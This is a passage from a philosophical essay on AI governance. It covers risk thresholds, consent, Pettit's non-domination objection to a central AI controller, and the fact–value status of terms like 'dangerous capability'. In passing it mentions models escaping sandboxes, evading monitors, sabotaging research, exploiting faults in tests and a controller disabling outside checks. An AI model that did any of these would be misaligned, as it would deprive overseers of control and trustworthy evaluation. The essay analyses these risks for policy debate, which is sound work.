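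*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares thresholds based on capability, computing power and risk, and offers guidance to speed up the use of risk-based thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company 0% for how it decides how much risk to tolerate, because the evaluators found no evidence that it had asked the public what level was acceptable or sought guidance from regulators. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that without a socially accepted level of risk, AI developers can use the vocabulary of safety engineering for thresholds that nobody can verify.

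A numerical limit on risk would help to separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. Once legislators had fixed the number, whether a model exceeded it would be a factual question, though a very hard one. Aircraft makers can estimate failure rates from tests of components, while estimates for AI depend on forecasts that differ by a factor of hundreds. A limit that covered only misuse and accidents would include a but leave out b. A fair version would also cap the chance that whoever enforces it entrenches itself in power.

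### Taking risks with other people's lives

Even if a developer's attitude to risk is perfectly consistent, their willingness to accept a 5% chance of catastrophe for faster growth doesn't show that everyone else has to accept it. In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in *Science* that the risks people accept by choice, such as skiing, are about a thousand times greater than the risks they accept when others impose them. His figure was rough, but if he was even partly right, AI should have to meet a much stricter risk limit than a sport does.

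The objection is sound, but it applies to both camps. Publishing a model's weights imposes a risk of misuse on people who never agreed to it. A central authority imposes a risk of tyranny, and a long delay leads to deaths from diseases that AI might have cured. No policy has everyone's consent, but the objection can limit how the choice gets made.

*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) considers whether someone choosing for others may use any rational attitude to risk, must use one particular attitude, or must defer to the attitudes of the people affected. The first option would let a company's chief executive or a regulator impose their own attitude to risk on everyone. Buchak thinks that people who choose for others should be cautious by default. That rules out reckless gambles, but it doesn't settle which policy is the gamble, as the earlier table showed.

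Deferring to people's own attitudes to risk is attractive but can conflict with adding up their welfare. Suppose a million people each face a separate gamble with a 90% chance of 100 and otherwise nothing, and each would rather have a certain 85. Across the whole group, the average result of the gambles is almost certain to be close to 90, so even a planner as cautious as they are will choose the gamble that all of them reject. The planner and the people agree about extinction or a worldwide tyranny, because everyone shares the result. But for many small cyberattacks that each hit someone different, a regulator who counted only totals would accept more harm than the public would.

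A similar conflict arises in a debate about fairness. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak asked how people should choose if they didn't know which position in society they would have, and concluded that the interests of the worse off should count for more. Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, replies that Buchak's approach, once it covers uncertain outcomes, recommends some choices that every rational individual would oppose. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects two of the approach's assumptions. Anyone who bases AI policy on what a cautious citizen would choose behind the veil is relying on an argument that philosophers still dispute.

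Decision-makers may also be less careful with other people's welfare than with their own. *Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion* reports a large Danish experiment with real money in which people who chose for others took more risk than people who chose for themselves when losses were possible. When losses weren't possible, both groups took the same amount of risk. If this carries over to AI, both company boards and government agencies will tend to accept more risk than the people who bear it would. This isn't necessarily a fault, since loss aversion may itself be a bias.

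The number of people who can impose the risk also matters. Suppose each of 20 independent developers has a 5% chance of being reckless enough to release a dangerous model. There is a 64% chance that at least one will, in which case everyone lives with the least cautious developer's decision. A single controller has only a 5% chance of being that reckless. But if that controller is reckless about its own power, or refuses a benefit that most people would take some risk to get, nobody else can choose differently. An elected legislature that set the acceptable levels of both risks, and revised them as the estimates changed, would answer this objection better than either the 20 developers or the controller.

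## The objection from non-domination

In a break-even ratio, tyranny is an outcome that central control makes more or less likely. Some decentralizers object to anyone holding the power that central control would give without having to answer to them for it, even if the controller always behaves well. Of all the arguments against centralizing AI, this comes closest to a pure disagreement about values, because people could agree about every outcome and still disagree about it. But it does depend on whether anyone outside could stop the controller, which is a question of fact.

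### The kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit has done more than anyone else to develop this objection, as part of a theory called republicanism (unrelated to the American party). His standard case is a slave whose kind master never beats him and lets him live as he likes. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) follows the Roman republicans in calling this slave unfree, because he can live as he likes only while the master wants him to. The Romans called this relationship *dominatio*, and Pettit defines freedom as non-domination. An employer who can fire people at will has a similar power over them, even if the employer would rather not have it.

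The main rival to freedom as non-domination is Isaiah Berlin's view of freedom as non-interference. Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could close one at will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes two cases in which the views conflict. In one, a slave learns to read his master's moods and so is punished less. In the other, a colony wins independence from an empire that mostly neglected it, and its new government passes more laws than the empire did. On Berlin's view, the slave has become freer and the colonists less free, which republicans find absurd. Berlin could reply that the colonists have gained self-government, which is valuable but isn't liberty.

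*Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) applies Pettit's 1996 definition of domination to technology companies. Under this definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere "with impunity and at will" in some of the other's choices. Interfering includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or deceiving someone about it. An AI controller that could, without consequences, cut off a hospital's access to its models or secretly make their answers worse would therefore dominate the hospital even if it never did either.

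Republicans call this kind of power arbitrary or uncontrolled. They don't mean that it is random, since a slave can learn to predict his master. They also accept some discretion, such as the Federal Reserve's, if officials have to answer for how they use it. But they disagree about what it takes to control power:

- Frank Lovett thinks that effective rules are enough, if everyone knows them and someone reliably enforces them.
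- Samuel Arnold and John Harris think that something must force the powerful to serve the interests of the people under them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018).
- Pettit thinks that the people under the power must control it themselves. In one of his examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. When Bob refuses to hand it over that evening, he is carrying out her instructions.

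The table applies these views to three people living under a central AI controller that has never interfered with them.

| Situation | Berlin | Lovett | Arnold and Harris | Pettit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone under a well-meaning project with no outside checks | Free | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree |
| A foreigner under an agency that strictly follows published US law | Free | Free | Depends on whether the law protects foreigners | Unfree |
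| An American under the same agency | Free | Free | Probably free | Free if voters and courts really control it |

The foreigner's case has a real example. In June 2026, the US government cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5, and they could not vote for or against the officials responsible.

### A safe, competent and well-meant project

Suppose that a single national AI project has run for 20 years without an accident or a theft. Its models have cured diseases, and its directors have never used them against an opponent. This would be a better record than that of any institution that has controlled a dangerous technology, but it wouldn't answer Pettit's objection. He objects to the directors having unchecked power over other people, even if they never abuse it. The record should reassure someone who fears that power corrupts, because that fear rests on a causal claim about how power affects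 the people who hold it.

The objection would also apply to a nonhuman controller. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) concludes that on Pettit's standard even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor would dominate citizens who had no effective way to contest its decisions. The paper compares this standard with fiduciary theory, which treats a ruler as a kind of trustee. The people a trustee serves don't need to have chosen it, but it must act in their interest and they must be able to revoke its authority. Fiduciary theory is more favourable to a well-run central project because it gives weight to good results. But people might not be able to revoke the authority of a system far more capable than they are.

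Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that automated government could *reduce* domination. They say an algorithm has no will of its own to impose on anyone and leaves less to the discretion and moods of officials. They accept that this works only if citizens have equal influence over the people who run the algorithm. Their argument also wouldn't cover an AI system that had developed its own goals.

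A related objection is that if an AI project got so far ahead that it could overrule every government, everyone else would suddenly lose their say over the future. That seems illegitimate even if most people later liked the results. Gaining influence by persuading people, or by selling them things they want, doesn't have this problem. A coalition of many countries would be more legitimate than a single company, but only if their citizens consented, and their consent would be hard to get if AI was improving very fast.

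This differs from Pettit's objection because it is about how a controller gets its power. A project that seized power and then submitted to courts and elections might satisfy Pettit but would still have acted illegitimately. If a project won a fair referendum and nobody could remove it afterwards, it would have gained power legitimately but would dominate people from then on.

### Whether anyone could stop the controller

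Neo-republicans such as Lovett and Pettit argue that a powerful party can't reduce its domination just by restraining itself, and that the checks have to come from outside. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy therefore does little to satisfy them, because Anthropic can rewrite it. Government control isn't enough either. In June the commerce secretary reserved the right to change the list of approved Mythos 5 users whenever he liked, a power that comes close to Pettit's definition of domination.

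Pettit describes three ways for people to control a government. They can limit its powers through law, checks and balances, and a duty to give reasons that all sides accept as relevant. They can contest its decisions in the courts, the media and the streets, and they can choose who holds office. Rivals and the option to leave may also help. Lovett points out that a worker who can easily find an equally good job doesn't depend much on their boss.

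The hardest factual question is whether such checks would survive once the controller had decisive power, meaning a lead so large that nobody could force it to do anything. There are reasons to doubt each of them:

- **Courts** need someone to enforce their rulings. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, add that the rules for reviewing government decisions assume that human officials made them, so judges may struggle to review decisions made by AI.
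- **Elections** constrain governments partly because governments need soldiers, taxpayers and civil servants. A controller with AI systems that could do the same work would need people much less.
- **Rivals** would be too weak to matter, by definition.
- **Exit** would be impossible if the controller operated worldwide.

Pettit doesn't think that a state dominates people just because they can't escape living under some state, since nobody designed the worldwide system of states. The founders of a single AI project couldn't use this defence if they had deliberately stopped everyone else from building a rival.

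The controller's behaviour is weak evidence of whether the checks on it work. Before it has decisive power, it may obey the courts because it has to. If it still obeys them afterwards, it does so by choice, like the kind master. Testing the people who are supposed to check it would give better evidence. For example, a legislature could hold an unannounced drill each year in which engineers from outside the project tried to shut down one of the project's data centres without help from its staff.

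| Check | Evidence that it controls the project | Evidence that it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Courts | Outsiders can carry out a ruling that the project opposes | The project decides which rulings apply to it |
| Elections | A new government can replace the directors and cut the computing budget within weeks | The directors choose their successors and fund the project from its own sales |
| Rivals | Outside auditors own models good enough to detect abuse | Auditors rely on access that the project can withdraw |
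| Exit | Customers can move to another provider within months | The project is the only provider of something they need |

The checks also need to be independent. Suppose each of the four has a 20% chance of failing against a controller with decisive power. If they fail independently, the chance that all four fail is only 0.16%. But if judges, election officials and auditors all rely on the project's own models, the project could disable every check at once, and that chance could be close to 20%.

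Researchers could also look for signs of fear. People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Researchers could recruit scientists who need the project's models, ask them to review its safety record, and randomly assign each review to be signed or anonymous. If the signed reviews were much kinder, the scientists would probably be afraid of losing access. A decision passes his "tough-luck test" if the people who lose out have reason to think that they were merely unlucky. A company that was refused a licence would have no such reason if the reviewers had published no criteria and allowed no appeal.

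If outsiders passed several drills in a row, people who object to unchecked power should object less to the project. If they failed even one, centralizers should stop calling the project accountable until someone fixed the problem, even if the project had never done any harm.

### Private companies and armed neighbours

Republican theorists traditionally distinguish *imperium*, domination by the state, from *dominium*, domination by private parties. Pettit wants the state to protect people from private domination through criminal law, liability for damage, and special rights for vulnerable groups such as workers and consumers. But a state strong enough to do this could also dominate people, so the people need to control it. Since private parties can dominate people too, a republican can't assume that keeping AI away from the government makes people freer.

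The leading AI companies already have a great deal of unchecked power. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) criticizes both the Nvidia letter on open weights and *Pacing the Frontier* for not questioning that power. The left-wing news site argues that companies with closed models can monitor users, raise prices and withdraw access, and that a system for pacing AI could make the same few companies indispensable to writing the rules. It also argues that publishing weights gives people a corporate product without any say over the data, computers or decisions behind it.

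The complaint fits Pettit's theory well. When Anthropic adopted its policy of silently degrading some answers, affected customers had no way to contest a decision they might not have noticed. Hamilton adds that national governments struggle to hold multinational technology companies accountable, partly because the companies change their products quickly. Customers can at least switch to another provider, but people who could be harmed by a company's AI without being its customers don't have that option, and they may need a right to sue or a vote on the rules.

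Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* argues that freedom depends on power being answerable to more than one authority, and that decentralization alone doesn't secure it, because small communities can also be oppressive. The essay suggests that a medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that rely on unsafe AI tools, and that a procurement officer could refuse to buy systems that don't meet a professional body's standards. A malpractice insurer could set its prices according to whether clinicians follow professional norms. Such checks could make AI companies answer to many bodies without a central regulator, though the essay admits that they wouldn't stop a few labs from controlling the most powerful models.

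Open weights reduce users' dependence on the developer, but they might also leave people at the mercy of anyone who can use a model to attack them. Andreas Schmidt imagines two equally skilled gunslingers in a place without law. Each could kill the other at any moment, so he thinks they dominate each other. Wide access to a model that made cyberattacks easy could put people in a similar position. Dorothea Gädeke, however, doubts that even a mugger dominates a victim unless society gives the mugger a higher status. On her view, an anonymous hacker might do terrible harm without dominating anyone.

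So decentralizers who appeal to non-domination need to show that the law could catch and punish attackers, or that victims could defend themselves. If attackers could act with impunity, the objection would count against decentralization as well as centralization.

### Is it only the probability that matters?

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that people care about how likely others are to interfere with them, and that republicans have misdescribed this concern. One of Kramer's examples is a gentle giant who could overpower everyone around him but has no interest in doing so. His neighbours seem to have lost very little freedom, if any.

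Suppose two AI controllers each have a 1% chance per year of abusing their power over you. The first is restrained by its directors' consciences and the second by the courts. Carter and Kramer would say that you are about equally free under both. Pettit would say that you are free only under the second, and that better directors would make the first kinder without reducing its domination over you.

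Republican theorists object that on a probability view, slaves could make themselves freer by flattering their masters. Carter and Kramer have a good reply. A slave who has to flatter his master can't both speak his mind and avoid punishment, so he has lost an important combination of options and is less free on their view too. The same applies to a scientist who praises an AI project to keep access to its models. The two sides still disagree about whether having a master makes someone less free if the master would never interfere, whatever anyone said or did.

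In practice, it would be hard to know that a controller was like this. Twenty years without abuse would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a yearly risk of abuse of up to 14%, and the next director might be worse. Someone who cares only about probabilities would therefore also want outside checks, though they would accept a good record as some reassurance. On this view, the objection to a benevolent controller becomes part of the forecast about tyranny, and evidence can settle much more of the dispute.

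It may also favour centralizing. Suppose a million people could use an open model to attack you, and each has a one in ten million chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one attack that year is about 9.5%, compared with 1% from the single controller. Pettit would ask whether the law could hold the attackers and the controller to account.

In *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, Carter and Shnayderman (2019) criticize a republican-inspired theory by Christian List and Laura Valentini. They argue that if the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree, unfreedom is everywhere, because almost anyone could interfere with anyone. Republicans can reply that they object only to people who could interfere with impunity, whereas a neighbour who broke your window might face the police. However, a threat of punishment works mainly by making interference less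 likely, so this reply moves republicans some way towards Carter and Kramer. Republicans still differ in insisting that the restraint should come from someone other than the powerful party.

### Could anyone ever be free of domination?

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that Pettit's ideal contradicts itself. To be free from domination by the government, the people must be strong enough to resist it. But a people that strong could also dominate any individual, so each person is at the mercy of either the government or everyone else.

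Pettit replies that the people could gather enough support to use this power only when they shared a complaint against the government. Lovett distinguishes groups that could act together in theory from groups that are ready to do so, and holds that only the latter dominate. The students in a classroom could force their professor out, but none of them expects the others to join in. When a homeless person walks into an expensive restaurant, the diners and staff can count on each other to get him out. This seems a reasonable answer, though unpopular minorities have often faced groups that were ready to act together against them.

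AI could change the argument in two ways. It might make it much easier for strangers to coordinate, which would turn more of the theoretical groups into real threats. Or it might make the people too weak to resist a government that no longer needed their work. In the second case, Simpson's contradiction would disappear, but only because the government would dominate everyone.

Even if Simpson is right, his argument doesn't help centralizers much, because people who can't be completely free of domination can still want less of it, and a controller with decisive power over the whole world would be an extreme case of it. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, concludes more cautiously that republican freedom may be possible, but that its requirement of protection is too vague to be sure. Anyone who uses the objection against an AI licensing agency should therefore say how much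 protection would satisfy them. Otherwise they could reject any agency, however many checks it had.

### Is the complaint really about inequality?

Niko Kolodny thinks that having a master is wrong because it makes one person subordinate to another, and that democracy matters because it gives citizens equal influence over the decisions that bind them. Callum MacRae makes a similar point about the gunslingers. They depend on each other's will, but neither is the other's inferior, so whatever is wrong with their situation isn't what was wrong with slavery.

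Pettit also cares about equal status, so the two views often agree. Both would condemn a project run by a small group that answered to nobody, and both could accept an agency under real democratic control. But they could disagree about AI in at least two cases:

- **Wide access to dangerous models.** If everyone could attack everyone else equally easily, a complaint about inequality would have little force, while Pettit could still object that people were exposed to uncontrolled interference.
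- **Rule by an AI system.** If a superintelligent system governed all humans in the same way, no person would be above any other. Someone who objected only to having human superiors might have no complaint, but Pettit would.

Few people who argue about AI governance have said which complaint they are making. One way to find out is to ask whether they would still object to a central controller with equal power over everyone, including its builders.

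### Can survival outweigh it?

A central controller might prevent a catastrophe, so people who accept the objection still have to decide how much weight to give it. One answer is that non-domination is an important good but not the only one. Parents, for example, have a great deal of unchecked power over small children, and most people think families are worth having anyway, though they also support laws that limit that power.

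On this answer, living under an unchecked controller has a cost, D, even if it never does anything wrong. The cost is certain, unlike the cost of tyranny, so centralizing is worth it only if:

aM > bT + D

The other letters mean the same as in the break-even ratio. On Ana's earlier figures (a = 3 points, b = 2 points, M = T), she would change her mind if she thought living under a kind but unchecked controller was more than 1% as bad as a misuse catastrophe. If AI companies would dominate her without the controller, she should count only the extra domination the controller adds. People who take this position have to accept that a large enough danger would justify having a master.

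Another answer is that we must not dominate people, whatever the benefits. Rainer Forst treats non-domination as such a constraint. Someone who agrees has to reject an unchecked controller even if that makes human extinction more likely and some people would rather accept the controller. But a company that risks everyone's life without their consent also has unchecked power over them. The constraint therefore seems to rule out reckless development as well, and to favour strong regulation that the public controls.

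A third answer is that survival comes first because people have to be alive to be free. This can justify a temporary controller. Suppose that someone wants to maximize the number of years that people live in freedom over the next century, and that nobody would dominate them without the controller. Let s₀ be the chance of avoiding a catastrophe without the controller and s₁ the chance with it. If any catastrophe would come at the start, they should accept the controller for at most:

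100 × (1 − s₀/s₁) years

If the controller raised the chance of survival from 90% to 93%, the limit would be about three years. For an increase from 50% to 93%, it would be 46 years. This answer works only if the controller returns its power on time, which brings back the question of who could make it do so. The Roman republic let its leaders appoint a dictator in an emergency, normally for no more than six months. This worked for centuries, until Sulla and then Caesar took the office with armies loyal to them personally.

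## Whether "dangerous capability" mixes fact and value

Sorting a dispute into facts and values assumes that the meanings of its words can be separated into factual and evaluative parts, which some philosophers doubt. If calling a capability "dangerous" both describes and condemns it, a centralizer and a decentralizer who disagree about the label may have no purely factual question to test.

In his July reply on open weights, Amodei called models without "dangerous capabilities" a public good and said testing should show whether open models add risk. A test can measure what a model does, but someone still has to decide which results make it dangerous.

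### Words that describe and judge

The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in 1985 for ideas such as cruelty and courage, which combine description with evaluation. Thin concepts such as good and wrong evaluate without describing much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives selfishness as an example. Calling an act selfish usually condemns it, but the word applies only to acts that put the person's own interests first. Williams thought that whether a thick concept applies depends on how the world is, and that thick concepts also give people reasons to act.

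Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher, used words like "cruel" to argue against the idea that every claim is either factual or evaluative. A historian can write that a king was cruel, or that his cruelty provoked a revolt, and it would be odd to ask whether the factual or the evaluative part of the word's meaning explains the revolt. He accepted that distinguishing facts from values is often useful, but denied that the distinction covers every claim.

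"Dangerous" is a borderline case between fact and value. Someone who calls an icy road dangerous is mostly predicting accidents. But AI companies attach instructions to their danger levels. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Separabilists think that a thick term combines a description and an evaluation that we can separate, at least in principle. Their best argument is that people often accept one without the other. Someone can agree that an act is an overt sexual display and see nothing wrong with it, so they avoid the word "lewd" or put it in scare quotes. Similarly, a decentralizer can agree that a model finds software flaws faster than any human and still refuse to call that ability dangerous. The two sides would then describe the model the same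 way but differ in their attitude to it.

Inseparabilists reply with an argument from the philosopher John McDowell. If "lewd" were a neutral description plus disapproval, an outsider who didn't share or even understand the disapproval could learn the description alone and predict which new acts the community would call lewd. McDowell thought outsiders couldn't do this, because only someone who grasps why the community cares about these acts can see what they have in common.

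OpenAI's list of dangerous capabilities covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In April 2025 the company stopped tracking persuasion and moved nuclear weapons to a list for further research. Its criteria for tracking a capability include a risk of "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An outsider who understood AI perfectly but cared about none of the harms could have used the criteria to predict these changes, which favours the separabilists. But the outsider couldn't have worked out the criteria without knowing what OpenAI cared about. If the company had counted serious damage to elections as severe harm, it might have kept persuasion.

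Separabilists also have a reply to McDowell. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka suggest that a thick term may only partly specify its description. "Dangerous capability" could mean an ability that makes certain harms likely enough to call for precautions, without specifying which harms or how likely. Two people could then agree on the term's meaning but disagree about which harms count and how likely they must be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McDowell's argument supports inseparability only if separable terms must have neutral equivalents, and that assumption is highly controversial.

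AI policy probably doesn't require settling this dispute. Legislators need a rule that both sides can apply, and they can write one without finding a neutral synonym for "dangerous". McDowell's argument doesn't rule this out, but it does suggest that the rule will miss some of the cases legislators care about and that they will have to keep rewriting it.

### What the companies' definitions contain

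OpenAI's "High" level covers capabilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and its "Critical" level covers those that create a new kind of threat. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones. The table lists the parts of each definition separately.

| Threshold | What a test can measure | What it assumes about attackers and defences | What someone has to judge |
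| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | How much more novices achieve with the model than with the tools of 2021 | Attackers have basic training and make known agents | How much help is "meaningful" |
| OpenAI High, cybersecurity | Whether the model automates whole attacks, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Bottlenecks now limit the number of attacks | How large a shift towards attackers is too much |
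| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | Whether experts can develop a new threat with the model, or the model can make a regulated or new one alone | Society has few safeguards against such a threat | How bad the threat must be to count as "highly dangerous" |
| OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | Whether the model can attack well-protected systems without human guidance | One attacker acting alone could cause a catastrophe | How many systems are "many" |
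| Anthropic CB-1 | How much the model helps people with, for example, a science degree | Such people would make and use a weapon | What counts as "significantly" helping, and as "catastrophic" damage |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Whether the model can replace one of a few hundred leading specialists | Attackers have millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and mainly lack specialists | Whether harm on the scale of Covid-19 is the right bar |

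The third column is factual, though hard to check. Police and intelligence agencies may know something about how many people try to make such weapons and what stops them. The last column is mostly evaluative.

Choosing a baseline involves a value judgement as well as technical questions. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, while for novel weapons Anthropic suggests the best AI models of 2023. Suppose that 5% of novices complete a task with the tools of 2021, 12% with today's free models and 14% with a new model. The new model nearly triples their success rate compared with the older baseline but raises it only slightly compared with the newer one. A company that keeps the older baseline has decided that it shouldn't use earlier releases to justify its own.

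Outsiders can't easily separate fact from value in a decision about a particular model. OpenAI sets some test scores in advance as warning signs, but its final decision also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". One commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that the framework doesn't give details of the tests.

### One result on both sides of the line

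Suppose that a trial finds that a model raises the share of small groups who complete the laboratory work for a weapon from 6% to 12%, and that everyone accepts the result. Suppose also that 20 groups try each year, that a tenth of those who succeed go on to attack, and that each attack kills 5,000 people. The model then adds:

20 × 0.06 × 0.1 × 5,000 = 600 expected deaths a year

If only two groups try each year, it adds 60.

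| | Accepts up to 100 expected deaths a year | Accepts up to 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 groups try (600 deaths) | Dangerous | Not dangerous |
| 2 groups try (60 deaths) | Not dangerous | Not dangerous |

In the top row, people who agree on every figure give different verdicts because they accept different amounts of harm. Someone might accept 1,000 deaths because they expect the same model to save more lives through medical research. In the left column, the verdict depends on the number of groups, which is a question of fact.

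Anthropic's own revisions have probably had similar effects. Until May 2026, CB-2 covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. It now covers only models that can stand in for world-leading specialists. On a plain reading, a model that greatly helped such a team but couldn't replace those specialists would meet only the old definition, though Anthropic calls the change a clarification.

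A doubling in the pace of AI progress can trigger Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The pace must double relative to both the rate expected without AI's help and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic measures progress as a multiple of "effective" computing power, so doubling a rate of 9 times a year means 81 times a year. Suppose the old record was 9 times a year, progress without AI's help would have slowed to 3 times, and researchers now measure 9 times. Progress has doubled compared with what would have happened without AI (3 × 3 = 9), but it has only matched the old record.

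In July 2026 Anthropic decided that this kind of case would not cross the threshold, because it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement and a steady trend may well stay steady. Someone more worried about a company's dependence on AI researchers could use the other comparison and reach the opposite conclusion from the same measurement.

Anthropic admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it has revised the definition twice since February. It revised CB-2 to better match the threat it had in mind. The revisions fit two explanations. An inseparabilist would say that the company's sense of what is worrying guides the definition, as McDowell's argument predicts, while a separabilist would say that Anthropic is finding the right description by trial and error.

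### "Safe", "misuse" and "concentration of power"

"Safe" usually means that the protections are good enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to the public. Reviewers ask whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". Tests can measure how often a model escapes its sandbox or how often monitors miss bad behaviour, but they can't determine what rate is sufficient.

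Whether a developer's safeguards are sufficient can also depend on its rivals. OpenAI's framework lets it reduce its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and judge that the overall risk won't meaningfully rise. Safeguards that were insufficient could therefore become sufficient because a rival released a model.

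A test can record whether a model writes a working attack on a piece of software, but whether that is "misuse" depends on who asked and why. Hugging Face's staff found this when guardrails blocked their investigation. The answer also depends on who has a right to attack. In his July reply, Amodei lists cyberattacks and biological attacks as misuse, and treats repression by authoritarian governments as a separate and more serious worry. A decentralizer might also count surveillance by an elected government as misuse.

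American competition authorities measure market concentration by adding up the squares of companies' market shares, so five equal companies score 5 × 20² = 2,000. Under the 2010 guidelines, that was a moderately concentrated market. Under the 2023 guidelines it is highly concentrated, because the authorities lowered the threshold for that label from 2,500 to 1,800. "Concentration of power" is harder to measure, since market shares don't show whether anyone can hold the companies to account. OpenAI says that competition stops power from concentrating in a single organisation, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Someone who objects to a handful of companies controlling AI would say that competition between them doesn't solve the problem.

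### When the evidence is enough

Replacing every loaded word with a number would still leave a problem, because test results are rarely certain. In a 1953 paper in *Philosophy of Science*, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgements as part of their scientific work. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk.

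Let p be the probability that a capability is dangerous, F the harm of a false alarm and M the harm of a missed danger. Treating the capability as dangerous has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and treating it as harmless has an expected cost of pM. So it makes sense to call it dangerous when:

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose that Ana, the centralizer, and Ben, the decentralizer, both put p at 10%. Ana thinks a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so she calls a capability dangerous once p reaches 5%. Ben thinks it is three times as bad, because a false alarm would give a licensing agency power that it might keep, so his threshold is 25%. Ana therefore says that the tests have found a dangerous capability and Ben says that they haven't, though they agree about what the tests show.

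OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra used several standards of proof. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out critical capabilities. On 18 August, OpenAI reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold, and on 1 September, after more tests, it gave a firm rating. It could have waited for proof and truthfully reported on 7 August that nobody had shown a critical capability. By announcing its doubts instead, it treated missing a danger as a worse mistake than raising a false alarm.

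Statistical convention can introduce the opposite standard. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues had about a 64% chance of missing a doubling of the odds of success. If the researchers used the usual 5% limit on false alarms, their design was about 13 times as likely to miss a doubling as to raise a false alarm, though they hadn't planned that ratio.

Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument in 2000 to choices that scientists make before they reach a conclusion. One of her examples is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Over the years, different pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and counted different numbers of tumours. Pathologists have to classify borderline slides one way or the other, and their choice makes either false positives or false negatives more likely.

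AI evaluators face many borderline cases. When a model completes a simulated attack by exploiting a fault in the test, counting the run as a success risks a false alarm, and discarding it risks missing a skill that would work elsewhere. In its framework, OpenAI tells testers to lean towards false alarms. They test a version of the model that rarely refuses, give it the best available tools, and treat the score as the minimum the model can do.

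Douglas doesn't think this makes scientific findings a matter of taste. In her view, values may help decide how much evidence is enough, but they must not replace it. This gives us a way to check whether someone is misusing values. As evidence accumulates, Ana's and Ben's verdicts should converge, because a probability of 1% or 90% falls on the same side of both their thresholds. If one of them still won't change their verdict, they are probably using their values in place of evidence.

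### Reporting probabilities, or declaring values

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. No single verdict would suit everyone anyway, because different uses need different standards. The evidence that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus might be good enough to give it to animals but not to children.

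This is attractive when applied to AI. A developer would publish "we put the chance that this model meets our threshold at 10%", and Ana, Ben and Congress could each apply their own standard. It would also keep the developer from hiding its values inside a word like "Critical".

Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 10%, and must have decided that the evidence for the figure was good enough. Jeffrey could answer that having a degree of confidence isn't the same as accepting a claim about it. Douglas's point is harder to avoid, because evaluators classify the borderline runs before they calculate a probability. They can reduce this problem by publishing the result under both classifications. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts when the doubtful runs count and 1 of 10 when they don't, readers can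 see how much the choice matters.

Probabilities also make poor triggers for a policy. A developer that had to pause at 10% could report 9%, and nobody could easily prove it wrong. Under-reporting is easier when the figure depends more on judgement. Anthropic (2026) said in February that ruling out that its model had crossed its earlier threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk that its model might sabotage research, so that the decision didn't rest on those assessments alone.

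Other philosophers accept that values will enter findings and want scientists to declare them. Kevin Elliott argues that these values should be transparent, represent society's priorities and be open to criticism from the people affected. An evaluator could state that it treats a missed danger as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and readers who preferred a ratio of three could adjust for it. But declaring the ratio doesn't give the evaluator the right to choose it for everyone.

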